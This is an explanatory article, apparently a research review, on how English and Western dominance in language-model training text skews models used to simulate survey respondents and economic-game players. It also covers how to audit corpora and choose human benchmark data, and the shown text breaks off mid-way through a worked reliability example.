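# Dominant-culture bias in language model training data and its effect on simulated social behaviour

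## How language models imitate people, and why their training text matters

A large language model is a computer program that calculates which words are likely to follow a stretch of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. Social scientists began using them to imitate people around 2022, and companies and pollsters followed. A model may answer an opinion survey as a Republican voter, or divide a sum of money as a participant in an economics experiment. It learns how people think and act entirely from text, and some cultures wrote far more of that text than others. This pulls the model's answers or behaviour towards the cultures best represented in its training text, an effect called dominant-culture skew. The skew matters most when the model has to imitate someone from another culture.

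### From text to simulated respondent

The training corpus is the text from which a model learns, and it includes web pages, books, news, social media posts and scientific papers. In pre-training, the first stage, the developer's software works through the corpus one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that actually came next would have received a higher probability. The trained model estimates p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁), the probability of a token given all the tokens before it. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) gives the example that after "Can you come", the word "home" is likely and "bananas" is not, while changing "come" to "eat" reverses the order. To produce a longer text, the program draws a token according to these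 probabilities, adds it to the end and calculates again.

The penalty in this procedure is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true next token. The average penalty is smallest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the text, so a perfectly pre-trained model would reproduce the proportions of its corpus. If nine in ten passages on dividing an inheritance described one country's customs, the model would describe those customs about nine times in ten when given a prompt about inheritance that mentioned no country.

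The model also learns the less common views from the remaining tenth. Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, compare a model to a random number generator. A model trained on millions of reports of random draws between 0 and 1 would return numbers from the whole range instead of always answering 0.5. Researchers who use models to simulate people hope that the right prompt will similarly bring out the less common views.

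A model after pre-training alone is called a base model. It continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions. In post-training, developers show the model examples of instructions with good responses, then adjust it using feedback from people or automatic checks. This produces an assistant that does what the user asks, including playing a role. One culture's norms can enter during post-training as well as pre-training. Companies use post-training to suppress harmful output, but Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) object in *Which Humans?* that real people do say harmful things and that societies disagree about what is offensive. It therefore matters whose feedback the developers collected.

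A persona prompt is the instruction that names the person or population to imitate, and a model under such an instruction is a simulated respondent. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, wrote portraits of about sixty words for real participants in the World Values Survey, which interviews people in dozens of countries about their values. A shortened prompt of that type might run:

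> Answer this survey as the following person would. You are a 68-year-old Australian man and a Roman Catholic. You have a traditional outlook and tend to trust strangers. Can a man ever be justified in beating his wife? Reply with one whole number from 1 (never) to 10 (always).

The most accurate model in Ziaei's study answered 1 to all 1,544 prompts containing this question, for respondents in eleven countries.

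### Two early studies

Argyle and colleagues at Brigham Young University wrote first-person backstories from the records of real survey participants and had GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, continue them. One backstory began, "Ideologically, I describe myself as conservative. Politically, I am a strong Republican." It went on to describe the speaker as white, male, upper-class and young, and stopped where he was about to list four words for supporters of the Democratic Party. GPT-3 supplied Liberal, Socialist, Communist and Atheist. The team then showed lists by people and by GPT-3 to 2,873 judges, who thought 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's were written by people.

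They knew that internet users are not a fair sample of Americans, and their remedy, "silicon sampling", has shaped the field since. Write V for a vote and B for a backstory. The overall vote is then

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B), summed over all backstories.

If a language model supplies both P(B), the mix of backgrounds in the sample, and P(V | B), the vote of a person with a given background, its P(B) reflects the people who wrote its training text. Argyle and colleagues instead took P(B) from the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, and used GPT-3 only for P(V | B). This corrects the mix of people in the sample but does not improve P(V | B), which is doubtful for a population that left little text behind.

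GPT-3 simulated American voters well. In its simulations, the Republican share of the two-party vote was 39.1% in 2012, 43.2% in 2016 and 47.2% in 2020, compared with 40.4%, 47.7% and 41.2% among survey participants. Simulated and reported votes matched in 85% to 89% of cases. Much of that success probably came from the party label in the backstory, since agreement was 97% for strong partisans but only 53% to 62% for pure independents, not far above chance. Argyle and colleagues limited their claims to US politics and asked others to test other fields.

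Horton and colleagues brought the idea to economics under the name *Homo silicus*, after *Homo economicus*, the rational agent of economic theory. Their first draft, from 2023, used GPT-3, and the February 2026 version uses dozens of newer models. One of its experiments repeats a question from 1986, in which a hardware store raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a storm. About 82% of the original participants called this unfair or very unfair. Horton and colleagues gave GPT-4 one of six political outlooks, from socialist to libertarian, and one of four new prices, and collected 100 answers for each of the 24 combinations. The model judged larger increases more harshly, and right-leaning personas were more tolerant, as one would expect. In about half of the combinations, however, all 100 answers were identical, which seems unlikely among 100 real conservatives or socialists.

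They recommend simulation mainly for piloting: trying out wordings and conditions cheaply before paying human participants, whose behaviour still has to confirm the result. (All three authors have a financial interest in Expected Parrot, which makes software for such simulations, and Horton advises Anthropic, a developer of models.)

### Who uses simulated respondents in 2026

Fewer people now answer surveys, which makes polling much more expensive. The University of Michigan's *AI Is Replacing Humans in Responding to Some Surveys* (2026) gives this as one reason for the interest in AI substitutes. *Polling Without People* (Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues, 2026) examined whether AI personas could mimic respondents in polls before the US midterm elections. For *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, Karpas (2026) interviewed researchers about simulated focus groups for political campaigns. The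 start-up Simile raised $200 million in July 2026 to build AI stand-ins for consumers, according to The Next Web's *To find out what customers think* (2026).

Opinions of their quality differ. Simile's head of product puts the accuracy of its responses at 85% to 99%, in The Star's *To know what your customers think, just ask their AI twins* (2026). Gallup, the polling company, is checking Simile's simulated answers against its own panel and says only that early results for the general population are close enough to justify more work. The Pew Research Center is more critical. Its report *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) found that simulated Americans gave poor estimates of public opinion, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Early studies and most later ones treat Americans as the easy population to simulate.

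### The narrow sample behind the model

Psychologists had a sampling problem long before language models. Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010), in *The Weirdest People in the World?*, used the acronym WEIRD for the Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies that supply most participants in behavioural research. They cite a count of samples in leading psychology journals from 2003 to 2007, in which 68% of participants came from the United States and 96% from Western industrialized countries, which have 12% of the world's population. Such narrow sampling is a problem when populations differ, and their review of the available comparisons found large differences in visual perception, fairness, cooperation and moral reasoning, with WEIRD participants often at the extreme. They still expected humans to share a great deal, but argued that such data could not show which traits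 were shared and which were local.

Psychology has broadened its sampling only slowly. Petrutiu, Birney and colleagues (2026), in *WEIRD but Also Inconsistent*, examined 1,293 samples in five British psychology journals from 2021 to 2023. Western countries supplied 67.6% of them, and Latin America, Eastern Europe, the Middle East and Africa together supplied 8.7%. For another 13.1%, the articles gave no country.

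Horton and colleagues write that language models get social information from published social science and from ordinary text in which people bargain, complain, review products and explain themselves. WEIRD participants dominate the published research. The ordinary text has a similar slant because, as Atari and colleagues note, people outside WEIRD societies are less likely to be literate, to be online, or to write where AI companies collect text. Atari and colleagues also asked GPT 1,100 times for ten ways an average person might complete the sentence "I am…". The lists favoured personal qualities such as being athletic or hard-working, which is how WEIRD people tend to describe themselves. People in many other societies more often mention family ties and social roles.

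Horton and colleagues answer this worry by arguing that economists mostly ask questions whose answers depend little on who is sampled, since people everywhere buy less when prices rise. This argument is persuasive for demand curves, but less so for the fairness of a price or the division of money between two players, which are the subjects of two of their five experiments. Henrich and colleagues found that populations differ on fairness, among other things. In the snow shovel experiment, the data from real people used as the human benchmark for the simulation came from residents of Toronto and Vancouver.

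Narrow sampling is also harder to detect in a model's answers than in a study. Readers of a study on American undergraduates can see who took part. A model will answer as a Nigerian farmer or a Kyrgyz teacher as fluently as it answers as a student in Ohio, and nothing in the answer shows how much text it is based on. Crockett and Messeri, in *AI Surrogates and Illusions of Generalizability in Cognitive Science*, warn that such surrogates could entrench narrow research while making its findings look more general than they are. A reply, *AI Tools Can Enhance, Not Threaten, Generalizability*, calls the critique "correct but incomplete", because researchers can also use language models as tools that make studies of diverse human participants easier to run. That seems right, but it defends a different use, and the two sides agree about models that replace participants.

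### Four ways an imitation can fail

A model's default answers can be skewed when the prompt names no population. Atari and colleagues asked GPT the World Values Survey questions without assigning it a country, and compared its answers with those of people in 65 nations. Its answers were closest to those from the United States and Uruguay, while Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were among the farthest. A model with this skew misleads anyone who asks it what "people" think. It might still imitate Ethiopians fairly well when asked, so its default answers don't show how it responds when the prompt names them.

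The average for a named population can be wrong too. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, reports a study in which models overestimated the moral concerns of Western nations and underestimated those of non-Western ones. On the question about wife-beating, real Kenyan respondents averaged 3.44 on the scale from 1 to 10, while Ziaei's most accurate model answered 1 for all of them. The model's answer is a false description of what Kenyans told the interviewers, even if one prefers it as a moral position, and it would mislead a charity planning a campaign against domestic violence.

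A simulation can get the average answer right and still have too little spread. If half the residents of a town answer 2 and half answer 8, a simulation in which everybody answers 5 has the right average but none of the disagreement. Spread retention measures this loss by dividing the standard deviation of the simulated answers by that of the human answers, so 1 is a match and 0, as in the town, means that all simulated people answer alike. Ziaei's most accurate model retained between 0.70 and 0.87 of the spread in five WEIRD countries but only 0.11 in Nigeria. Yet it matched the individual answers of Nigerians more often than those of Americans (60.9% against 53.1%), so someone who looked only at accuracy would have concluded that Nigeria was the safer country to simulate.

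Surveys do not detect the last kind of failure, wrong behaviour in interaction. In one game that Horton and colleagues simulated, player A can take a guaranteed 500 or let player B decide whether A receives 800 or nothing. A's choice depends on what A expects B to do, and B's depends on how B thinks one should treat a person who has taken that risk. A model could reproduce a country's survey answers about trust and still play this game like someone from elsewhere. In a simulated society, such errors may compound because each agent's move becomes part of the next agent's prompt.

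The question of whether language models can simulate people therefore has to be narrowed to whether a given model, with a given prompt, can stand in for a given population on a given topic. Horton and colleagues accept that without human data no statistical method can guarantee the answer in a new setting. They suggest, as a rule of thumb, trusting simulations more in settings that the internet covers well. By that rule, simulations deserve the least trust for populations that have left the least text. Survey researchers and psychologists have often neglected the same populations, so the lack of human data that makes a cheap simulation tempting also makes it hard to check.

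## Examining what the training text contains

Horton and colleagues advise trusting simulations more in settings that the internet covers well. Following this advice requires knowing what a training corpus covers, which an audit can partly establish. Most large corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive that adds about two billion web pages with each crawl. Developers extract the text, sort it by language, and remove duplicates and pages that seem low-quality. Any of these steps can change whose writing the model learns from.

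Dodge, Sap and colleagues set the pattern for such audits in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021). They examined C4, an English corpus that Google built from Common Crawl's April 2019 pages. They counted the websites supplying the text, located their servers, looked at the words around the names of ethnic groups, and compared the pages the filters kept with the pages the filters removed.

### Share of text by language

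Language is the easiest property of training text to count. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi, 2026) reports that English was the main language of 40.58% of pages in the July 2026 crawl, Turkish of 1.35%, Persian of 0.70% and Arabic of 0.65%. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) lists page shares in the March crawl for 30 languages, along with their numbers of speakers, including people who learned the language later in life. The table below covers eight of these languages, and its last two columns assume a world population of 8.3 billion.

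| Language | Share of pages (%) | Speakers (millions) | Speakers as share of world population (%) | Page share ÷ speaker share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 41.06 | 1,500 | 18.1 | 2.3 |
| German | 5.98 | 135 | 1.6 | 3.7 |
| Chinese | 4.99 | 1,100 | 13.3 | 0.38 |
| Spanish | 4.66 | 560 | 6.7 | 0.69 |
| Indonesian | 1.10 | 200 | 2.4 | 0.46 |
| Arabic | 0.65 | 370 | 4.5 | 0.15 |
| Icelandic | 0.038 | 0.37 | 0.0045 | 8.5 |
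| Tagalog | 0.010 | 80 | 1.0 | 0.010 |

Arabic's 370 million speakers are 4.5% of the world's people, but Arabic makes up only 0.65% of the pages, roughly a seventh of what it would have if every person on earth had an equal share. Arabic has a thousand times as many speakers as Icelandic but only 17 times as many pages.

The ratio depends on who counts as a speaker. About three-quarters of English speakers learned it as a second language, and many of them probably write little English online. Counting only native speakers raises the English ratio from 2.3 to about 9.

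Datasets prepared for AI are more skewed toward English than the web is. In *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026) analysed about 550,000 datasets on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. English accounted for 57.4% of that data, compared with 42.1% of Common Crawl pages and 18.5% of the world's speakers. The corresponding figures were 1.0%, 5.6% and 14.3% for Chinese, and 0.2%, 0.7% and 4.1% for Arabic. The Hugging Face shares are rough because uploaders label the languages themselves and many leave the field empty.

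The page counts also contain errors. Common Crawl's language detector recognizes 160 of the roughly 7,000 spoken languages, and Burkert and colleagues warn that it probably undercounts those in non-Latin scripts. The crawler has also requested English content from websites, which may lead multilingual sites to return their English versions. OBDILCI's *WWW State of Multilingualism* gives very different estimates for the whole web in April 2026: about 20% English, 19% Chinese and 3.8% Hindi. *Chitrakshara* (2026), which describes a dataset of Indian-language pages, puts Hindi at only about 0.2% of Common Crawl. If OBDILCI is even roughly right, the crawler misses a great deal of Hindi and Chinese writing. For an audit, the crawl's figures still matter more than the web's, because a model can't learn from pages that nobody collected.

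Common Crawl acknowledges that its data has always leaned towards English and now asks speakers of other languages to suggest websites. Thom Vaughan, one of its engineers, reported 266 contributions from 67 people, containing over 4,700 web addresses. This is a small start, although each address can lead the crawler to many more pages.

Corpus builders can also change the balance of languages. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *CulturaX*, report that more than half of their open corpus of 6.3 trillion tokens in 167 languages is non-English. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025), in *FineWeb2*, built a corpus of 5 billion documents in over 1,000 languages from the roughly 60% of Common Crawl text that FineWeb, an earlier English corpus, had left out. However, *DCAD-2000* (2025) criticizes FineWeb2 because few of its languages come with much text.

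### Why language share is a poor measure of culture

Tagalog has the lowest ratio in the table, about a hundredth of an equal share. This understates how much Filipinos write, because most of the Philippine web is in English, as Burkert and colleagues note. The 0.010% for Tagalog therefore omits most Filipino writing, which is counted in the 41% for English along with text from Nigeria, India, the United States and many other societies.

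Arabic is used in more than twenty countries, and its standard written form differs from the varieties people speak at home. Persian, Dari and Tajik are closely related, but Mortazavi and colleagues treat them separately because most of the "Persian" resources they reviewed come from Iran. Those resources are of little use to Afghans. One Persian corpus has 72.9 billion tokens and another has nearly 20 million blog posts, but private conversation and regional usage remain scarce even for Iranians. A model trained on these corpora may learn much more about how Iranian bloggers argue about marriage than about how a village family arranges one.

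Another problem is that adding translated text in a language may improve a model's grammar without teaching it anything about the people who speak that language. Mortazavi and colleagues list a corpus of 554,621 lines of film subtitles in English and Persian. A Persian subtitle for an American film counts as Persian text, although the characters date, tip and sue as Americans do.

### Where the pages were published

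Place of publication gives an auditor a closer indication of which society a text comes from. Common Crawl sorts pages by the ending of their web address. In its 2026 figures, European endings such as .de and .fr account for 29.70% of pages, Asian ones for 8.89%, South American ones for 2.97% and African ones for 0.61%. Africa has almost a fifth of the world's people, but its countries' endings together account for fewer pages than .edu (0.87%), which belongs mostly to American universities. Another 44.95% of pages end in .com or .net and could come from anywhere.

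Dodge and colleagues located the servers hosting C4's pages and estimated that 51.3% of the pages came from the United States. India had 3.4% as many pages as the United States, the Philippines 0.1%, Pakistan 0.06% and Nigeria 0.03%, although all four countries have tens of millions of English speakers. The figures for these four countries are probably too low, since a Nigerian newspaper, for example, may rent a server in Virginia. But even if Nigeria's true figure were ten times higher, it would have less than one page for every 300 American ones.

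The two methods have different errors, so it makes sense to use both. Population explains only part of the result. *Corpus of Global Language Use*, an older project that divided Common Crawl text by world region, also attributes the differences between regions to internet access, the number of sites indexed and the project's own cleaning decisions.

Anyone can now repeat these counts using the index of the April 2026 crawl, which Hugging Face hosts. The index has one row for each of the crawl's 2.19 billion pages, with columns for language, website and address ending. Searching all of it takes a few minutes and costs a few cents. Someone who wants to simulate Nigerians could count the English and Hausa pages on addresses ending in .ng, then use the index to find the text and read a sample.

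### Who writes, and about whom

Web pages seldom state their authors' age, class or nationality. Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) partly addressed this in *AboutMe* by collecting 10.3 million "about me" descriptions from websites and extracting the creators' interests, occupations and locations. The method covers only people who describe themselves on their own websites and misses those whose words appear on other people's sites.

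Publishers are easier to identify. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) matched English FineWeb against a list of state media outlets and found that these outlets supplied 0.2% to 0.5% of pages in crawls from 2013 to 2020. Chinese state media also appear in CulturaX.

Language models now write some of the training text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimated how many Common Crawl pages contain text that AI wrote or edited, up to August 2026. The share has grown faster on English-only pages than on others, and the difference in growth widened from 3 to 6 percentage points a year. Developers also add synthetic text deliberately. Wilson and colleagues cite Microsoft's Phi-4, for which it made up about 40% of some 10 trillion training tokens. A model trained on such text may pick up another model's portrayal of how Kenyans or Koreans think, and counting the text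 by language or address would not reveal this.

The auditor next checks how the text describes different groups of people. Dodge and colleagues compared the emotional tone of words near the names of groups in C4 and found that 73.2% were positive around "Jewish" and 65.7% around "Arab". To learn whether members of a group wrote these descriptions, the auditor also has to compare who each text describes with who wrote it.

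Outsiders can write most of the text in a community's language or about its people. Sverker Johansson, a Swede, wrote the program that generated most of the articles in the Cebuano Wikipedia. Cebuano is a Philippine language with about 20 million speakers, but few of them helped write those articles. Pages that mention the Maasai probably come more often from safari companies, aid agencies and anthropologists than from Maasai people. A model that learned from such pages might answer a survey the way visitors imagine a Maasai herder would. There may also be little older local writing to balance these pages. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) point out in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* that models do worse on the history of communities whose records were digitized late or unevenly.

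Software can find pages that mention a society, but it is bad at telling whether an insider wrote them. For a single population, people who know the society can feasibly read a random sample instead. With a sample of 200 pages, the estimated share written by insiders has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, which is precise enough to distinguish mostly local text from mostly foreign text.

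### What filters remove

Filtering starts with language identification. If the detector has no label for a language, its pages are dropped or labelled as another language. Developers also discard pages when the detector's confidence falls below a threshold. Penedo and colleagues found that for Swahili even a low threshold of about 0.3 removed almost 65% of the pages. Small models trained on the remaining text did best, so much of the lost text was probably noise or not Swahili. The researchers set a separate threshold for each language because a single strict one, suited to Arabic or Russian, would have removed even more Swahili.

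Filtering with crude word lists can disproportionately remove text by or about minority groups. Google's script for C4 dropped every page that contained a word from a list of obscenities and sexual terms. Dodge and colleagues estimated that this removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White American English. The script also removed many harmless pages by or about gay people.

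A quality classifier makes a less obvious choice. OpenAI's filter for GPT-3 is a well-documented example:

1. The developer picks a collection of "good" text. OpenAI used Wikipedia, books and web pages that Reddit users had recommended.
2. The developer takes ordinary crawled pages as a contrast.
3. A small program learns which words distinguish the two collections. For any page x it then calculates a score between 0 and 1, q(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b)), where x lists the page's word features, w holds a learned weight for each feature and b is a constant.
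4. The program scores every page in the crawl, and the developer keeps the high scorers, sometimes with a few low scorers chosen at random.

The score estimates how much a page resembles the chosen collection, not how true or useful it is. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) tested a reconstruction of this filter on articles from American high school newspapers. Articles from larger schools in richer, better educated and more urban areas scored higher. The scores also did not track factual accuracy or literary prizes. These pupils all lived in one country and wrote for the same kind of publication, so the differences are probably larger between, say, an American encyclopedia and a Ghanaian discussion forum.

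Lucy and colleagues extended the test to website owners around the world and to ten filters. Some quality filters effectively selected by topic, and language filters sometimes missed English from particular regions. These misses matter for populations that write mainly in their own variety of English, because the filter deletes the text that an audit by language would use to find them.

Filters for other languages often use Wikipedia as their standard too. Nguyen and colleagues trained a simple language model on Wikipedia and removed pages whose wording the model rated as improbable. They set the cut-offs separately for each language, at the 10th or 90th percentile of each measure, so that pages in small languages did not have to meet standards set for English. Within each language, however, the filter still favours encyclopedic prose over gossip, jokes and quarrels, from which a model can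 learn more about how people treat each other. Common Crawl describes a 2026 classifier for six low-resource languages that uses translated synthetic text as its example of good writing. The classifier may well remove noise, but it could also favour pages that read like translations over those that sound local.

Developers have a good reason to filter. In Penedo and colleagues' experiments, models trained on filtered text scored higher on tests of reading comprehension, general knowledge, language understanding and common sense in nine languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Swahili. None of the tests measured whether a model could reproduce the opinions or behaviour of a population, so a filter that improves an assistant could still make a simulation worse.

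### Corpora that outsiders cannot inspect

All of these checks require the text, or at least an index of it, and developers of the leading commercial models publish neither. Nguyen and colleagues complained in 2023 that even developers who released their models often withheld the data. Outsiders don't know which filters a company applied, how often it repeated each source, what it bought from publishers or how much text it generated itself. They usually know even less about post-training, including who supplied the feedback and what those people found offensive.

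One substitute is to audit an open corpus and assume that the hidden one resembles it. This assumption has some support for languages. Burkert and colleagues tested 53 models on translation and found a correlation of 0.86 between a language's translation quality and the logarithm of its Common Crawl share. Whatever text companies add to the public web data has not erased the web's ranking of languages, though the gap between languages is narrowing with newer models. The correlation does not show that the models learned about the same societies, since a model could learn to translate Swahili well from text that is mostly foreign news.

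A more direct substitute is to test the model for traces of particular texts. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, gave commercial models the first half of distinctive phrases from Chinese state media. The models produced the expected second half 3% to 10% of the time, at least as often as they completed phrases from ordinary web text. An auditor could do the same with proverbs, local news or forum posts from the population of interest. A completed phrase is good evidence that the model was trained on the text or a copy of it, but a failure is only weak evidence that it wasn't, because models memorize only a small part of their training text. The test also can't measure how large a share of the corpus such text made up.

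Researchers who need to know that share can use a model with a published training corpus, though it may be less capable than the best commercial models.

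## Choosing the human data to compare with

Researchers need answers or decisions from real people to find the errors in a simulation, however much they know about the training corpus. The people in this human benchmark should resemble the population named in the persona prompt. Researchers need their individual responses to check the spread as well as the average. It helps if people in other countries answered the same questions, since a model can get every country roughly right and still get the differences between countries wrong. It also matters how much the benchmark's figures would change if someone collected the data again.

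### Surveys and field experiments

Ziaei and Atari and colleagues both compared models with the World Values Survey, an obvious choice for opinions because it covers many topics and anyone can download the individual answers. In its seventh wave, the World Values Survey sampled adults who had lived in a private household in the country for six months, whatever their citizenship or language. It required an effective sample of 1,200 people in most countries and 1,500 in large, diverse ones such as China. (An effective sample of 1,200 is as precise as a simple random sample of that size.)

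The European Values Study, a sister project of the World Values Survey, asks many of the same questions. GESIS, a German research institute, combines the two in its *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset*, which covers 92 countries and territories but has only 231 variables, compared with the World Values Survey's 613. The European Values Study's *Integrated Values Surveys (IVS) 1981-2022* merges every wave of both projects, which makes it suitable for testing whether a model can follow changes over time. For simulating a country's present population, the latest survey alone is better, since pooling them all would mix in people who answered decades ago.

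For economic behaviour, the Global Preferences Survey comes closer to what people do. In *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*, Falk, Becker and colleagues (2018) measured patience, risk-taking, altruism, trust, and two kinds of reciprocity (returning favours and punishing unfair treatment). To choose the questions, they had German undergraduates make decisions for real money and kept the 12 survey questions that best predicted those decisions. In one survey task, people choose between 100 euros today and 154 euros in a year. Anyone who takes the money today is then offered 185 euros for waiting, and five such choices place each person at one of 32 levels of patience. The sums are hypothetical, and the researchers scaled them to each country's median income.

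Only experiments show what people do when real money is at stake. Joseph Henrich, who also led the review of WEIRD samples, organized two rounds of such experiments. *‘Economic Man’ in Cross-cultural Perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues) describes games with foragers, herders and small farmers in 15 societies. The main one was the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (Henrich and 13 co-authors, 2010) reports a second round, which used random samples of adults, set stakes at one day's local wage and tested whether players understood the rules.

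| Benchmark | People | Places | Collected | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey, wave 7 | 97,220 | 66 countries and territories | 2017–2023 | Stated values and beliefs |
| Integrated Values Surveys | 666,907 | 118 countries and territories | 1981–2022 | Values and beliefs over time |
| Global Preferences Survey | 80,000 | 76 countries | 2012 | Six economic traits |
| Field experiments, first round | 564 pairs in the ultimatum game | 15 small-scale societies | Late 1990s | Division of real money, contributions to a group |
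| Field experiments, second round | 2,148 | 15 populations | Published 2010 | Division of real money, punishment of unfairness |

The experiments include people whom surveys often miss, but the samples are small. In the first round, only ten pairs of Kazakh herders played the ultimatum game. If their offers had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the average would have a margin of error of about ten points, so a comparison would reveal only large errors by a model. Procedures in that round also varied. In Lamalera, on the Indonesian island of Lembata, players divided packs of cigarettes instead of cash because using cash would have looked like gambling. The researcher working with the Aché of Paraguay explained the game by comparing it to sharing meat. A simulation of the Aché game should use the same comparison, because otherwise an effect of wording could be mistaken for a cultural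 difference.

Other benchmarks cover a single topic, such as everyday norms in 90 societies or moral judgements in 48 nations.

### What can distort the comparison

People tend to give more socially acceptable answers to an interviewer than on a web form. In the World Values Survey's seventh wave, Kenyans spoke to an interviewer in person, while Americans answered online or by telephone. The Kenyan average of 3.44 on wife-beating may therefore be too low, in which case the model that always answered 1 was even further from Kenyans' real views.

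Online samples can make a model look better than it is. They leave out people who are not online, who also wrote little of the model's training text. Because the sample and the training data miss the same people, comparing the model with the sample can't reveal its errors about them.

Student samples raise a similar worry, and most participants in the Global Study of Everyday Norms were students. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) reports that student averages and full-sample averages correlated at 0.98 across 54 societies. This is only mildly reassuring, because students made up most of the full samples, so it is little evidence of how farmers or pensioners would have answered.

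A survey described as national may still exclude many residents. In the United Arab Emirates, the Global Preferences Survey left out non-Arabs, who make up more than half of the adult population. In India, the World Values Survey interviewed people only in Hindi, which makes it a poor benchmark for those who speak only Tamil or Bengali. The Global Preferences Survey used eleven Indian languages.

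Translation can make cultures appear to differ when they do not. The appendix to Falk and colleagues' *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* describes a trial in 22 countries, in which 10 to 15 people per country explained the questions in their own words. The word "lottery" troubled some Muslim participants, so the team changed it to "draw". Some people in countries with high inflation said they would always take the money today. The team added an instruction for everyone to assume stable prices, so that distrust of the currency would not look like impatience. The trial included only one sub-Saharan African country, Kenya, and no Latin American countries, so similar problems in those regions may have gone unnoticed.

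Rating scales cause problems even when the translation is perfect. If people in one country favour the ends of a scale and people in another favour the middle, their averages and spreads can differ even though their opinions do not. A model that doesn't reproduce this habit may look too uniform. Falk and colleagues reduced the problem by combining ratings with concrete choices, which make up 71% of the patience score, but their trust score comes from a single rating from 0 to 10. Eriksson and colleagues subtracted a model's average error for each society before comparing its accuracy across societies. This prevents a local habit of giving high ratings from counting against the model, but it also hides any real error the model makes about how strict a society is.

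The human data may also be out of date. Americans answered the seventh wave of the World Values Survey in spring 2017 and Indians in mid-2023, while the Global Preferences Survey dates from 2012. A model might describe Americans in 2026 correctly and still not match the 2017 data. Naming the survey year in the persona prompt makes the comparison fairer, if the model can distinguish between the years.

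Nationality is a rough stand-in for culture in both benchmarks and prompts. Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, notes that language-model research rarely defines culture and relies on proxies such as region and language. Four of the 15 populations in Henrich's second round were in Kenya, including Orma herders, who bought 72% of their calories at market, and Gusii farmers, who bought 28%. Groups within a single population can also differ. In the first round, Hadza foragers in a large camp offered 40% of the money on average, compared with 27% in small camps. In the Global Preferences Survey, differences between countries account for only 7.0% to 13.5% of the variation among individuals, depending on the trait. A benchmark that publishes only national averages would leave most human variation untested.

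### When the model has already read the results

A model may have learned the benchmark's results from its training corpus. The World Values Survey's data are free to download, and Center for Political Studies' *WVS World Values Survey* mentions more than 4,000 publications. A model trained on text that reports how many Swedes trust strangers can repeat the figure without having learned anything else about Swedes. This is called leakage, and it makes a model look better than it is. Leakage matters because researchers mostly want to simulate answers to questions nobody has asked, where the model has no published result to repeat.

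Results can also leak in through the prompt. For *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations*, González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja (2025) searched Google for what characterizes each of six small-scale societies, turned the search results into cultural profiles, and had GPT-3.5 play economic games as a member of each society. Henrich and colleagues had already published ultimatum game results for five of the six, and the simulated results broadly resembled them. The search could easily have returned a page about those experiments, and their results might also have been in the model's training data. No results had been published for the sixth society, the Yanomami of Venezuela and Brazil, so none could leak, but there were also no human data to check the simulation against.

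The cleanest test uses answers that nobody had published when the developer collected the training text. The researcher switches off web search, records the model's predictions and compares them with the new data. Several surveys offer this opportunity:

- The World Values Survey's eighth wave began in January 2024 and was planned to run through 2026. *Tracking the Pulse of the People* reports that fieldwork in South Africa is complete, with a sample roughly three times as large as in other countries.
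- Fieldwork for the European Values Study's *Survey 2026* started in December 2025.
- GESIS's *International Social Survey Programme* plans a preliminary release of its 2025 survey on work in April 2027. Anyone who records a model's predictions before then can rule out recall of the published data.

Many attitudes change slowly, so when a survey repeats a question, a model could do well on the eighth wave by reproducing the seventh-wave average from its training data. The researcher can test whether the model predicts the eighth-wave results better than the seventh-wave average does, or use only new questions.

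Without a new survey, researchers can test whether the model has memorised the existing one by asking it for the published figure, or by giving it the first half of a questionnaire item to complete, as Waight and colleagues did with phrases from state media. If the model's simulated answers are accurate mainly where it can also quote the result, recall probably explains the accuracy. A failure to quote the result, like a failure to complete one of those phrases, is little evidence that the model did not see it in training.

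A stronger check is to write new questions similar to the published ones and ask a new sample of people to answer them. If a model's answers correlate with national averages at 0.7 for the published questions but 0.4 for the new ones, much of its apparent skill was probably recall, unless the new sample was so small that no model could have done well.

### The human ceiling

Two samples of the same population rarely give exactly the same average, and a person who answers a question twice may answer differently. This variation limits how closely even a perfect model can be expected to match the benchmark, a limit called the human ceiling.

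The ceiling for national averages is easy to calculate. Let V be the variance of the true averages across countries, s the standard deviation of answers within a country, and n the number of people sampled in each country. The reliability of the survey's averages is then

ρ = V / (V + s²/n).

Two independent surveys of this size would correlate at about ρ. A model whose answers matched every true average would correlate with either survey at about √ρ, which is higher because only the survey contains sampling error. Dividing a model's correlation with a survey by √ρ therefore estimates the correlation between its answers and the true averages.

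Take a question with answers from 0 to 10, where the true averages have a standard deviation of 0.4 across countries and s is 2.5. Suppose a model's answers correlate with the survey averages at 0.60.

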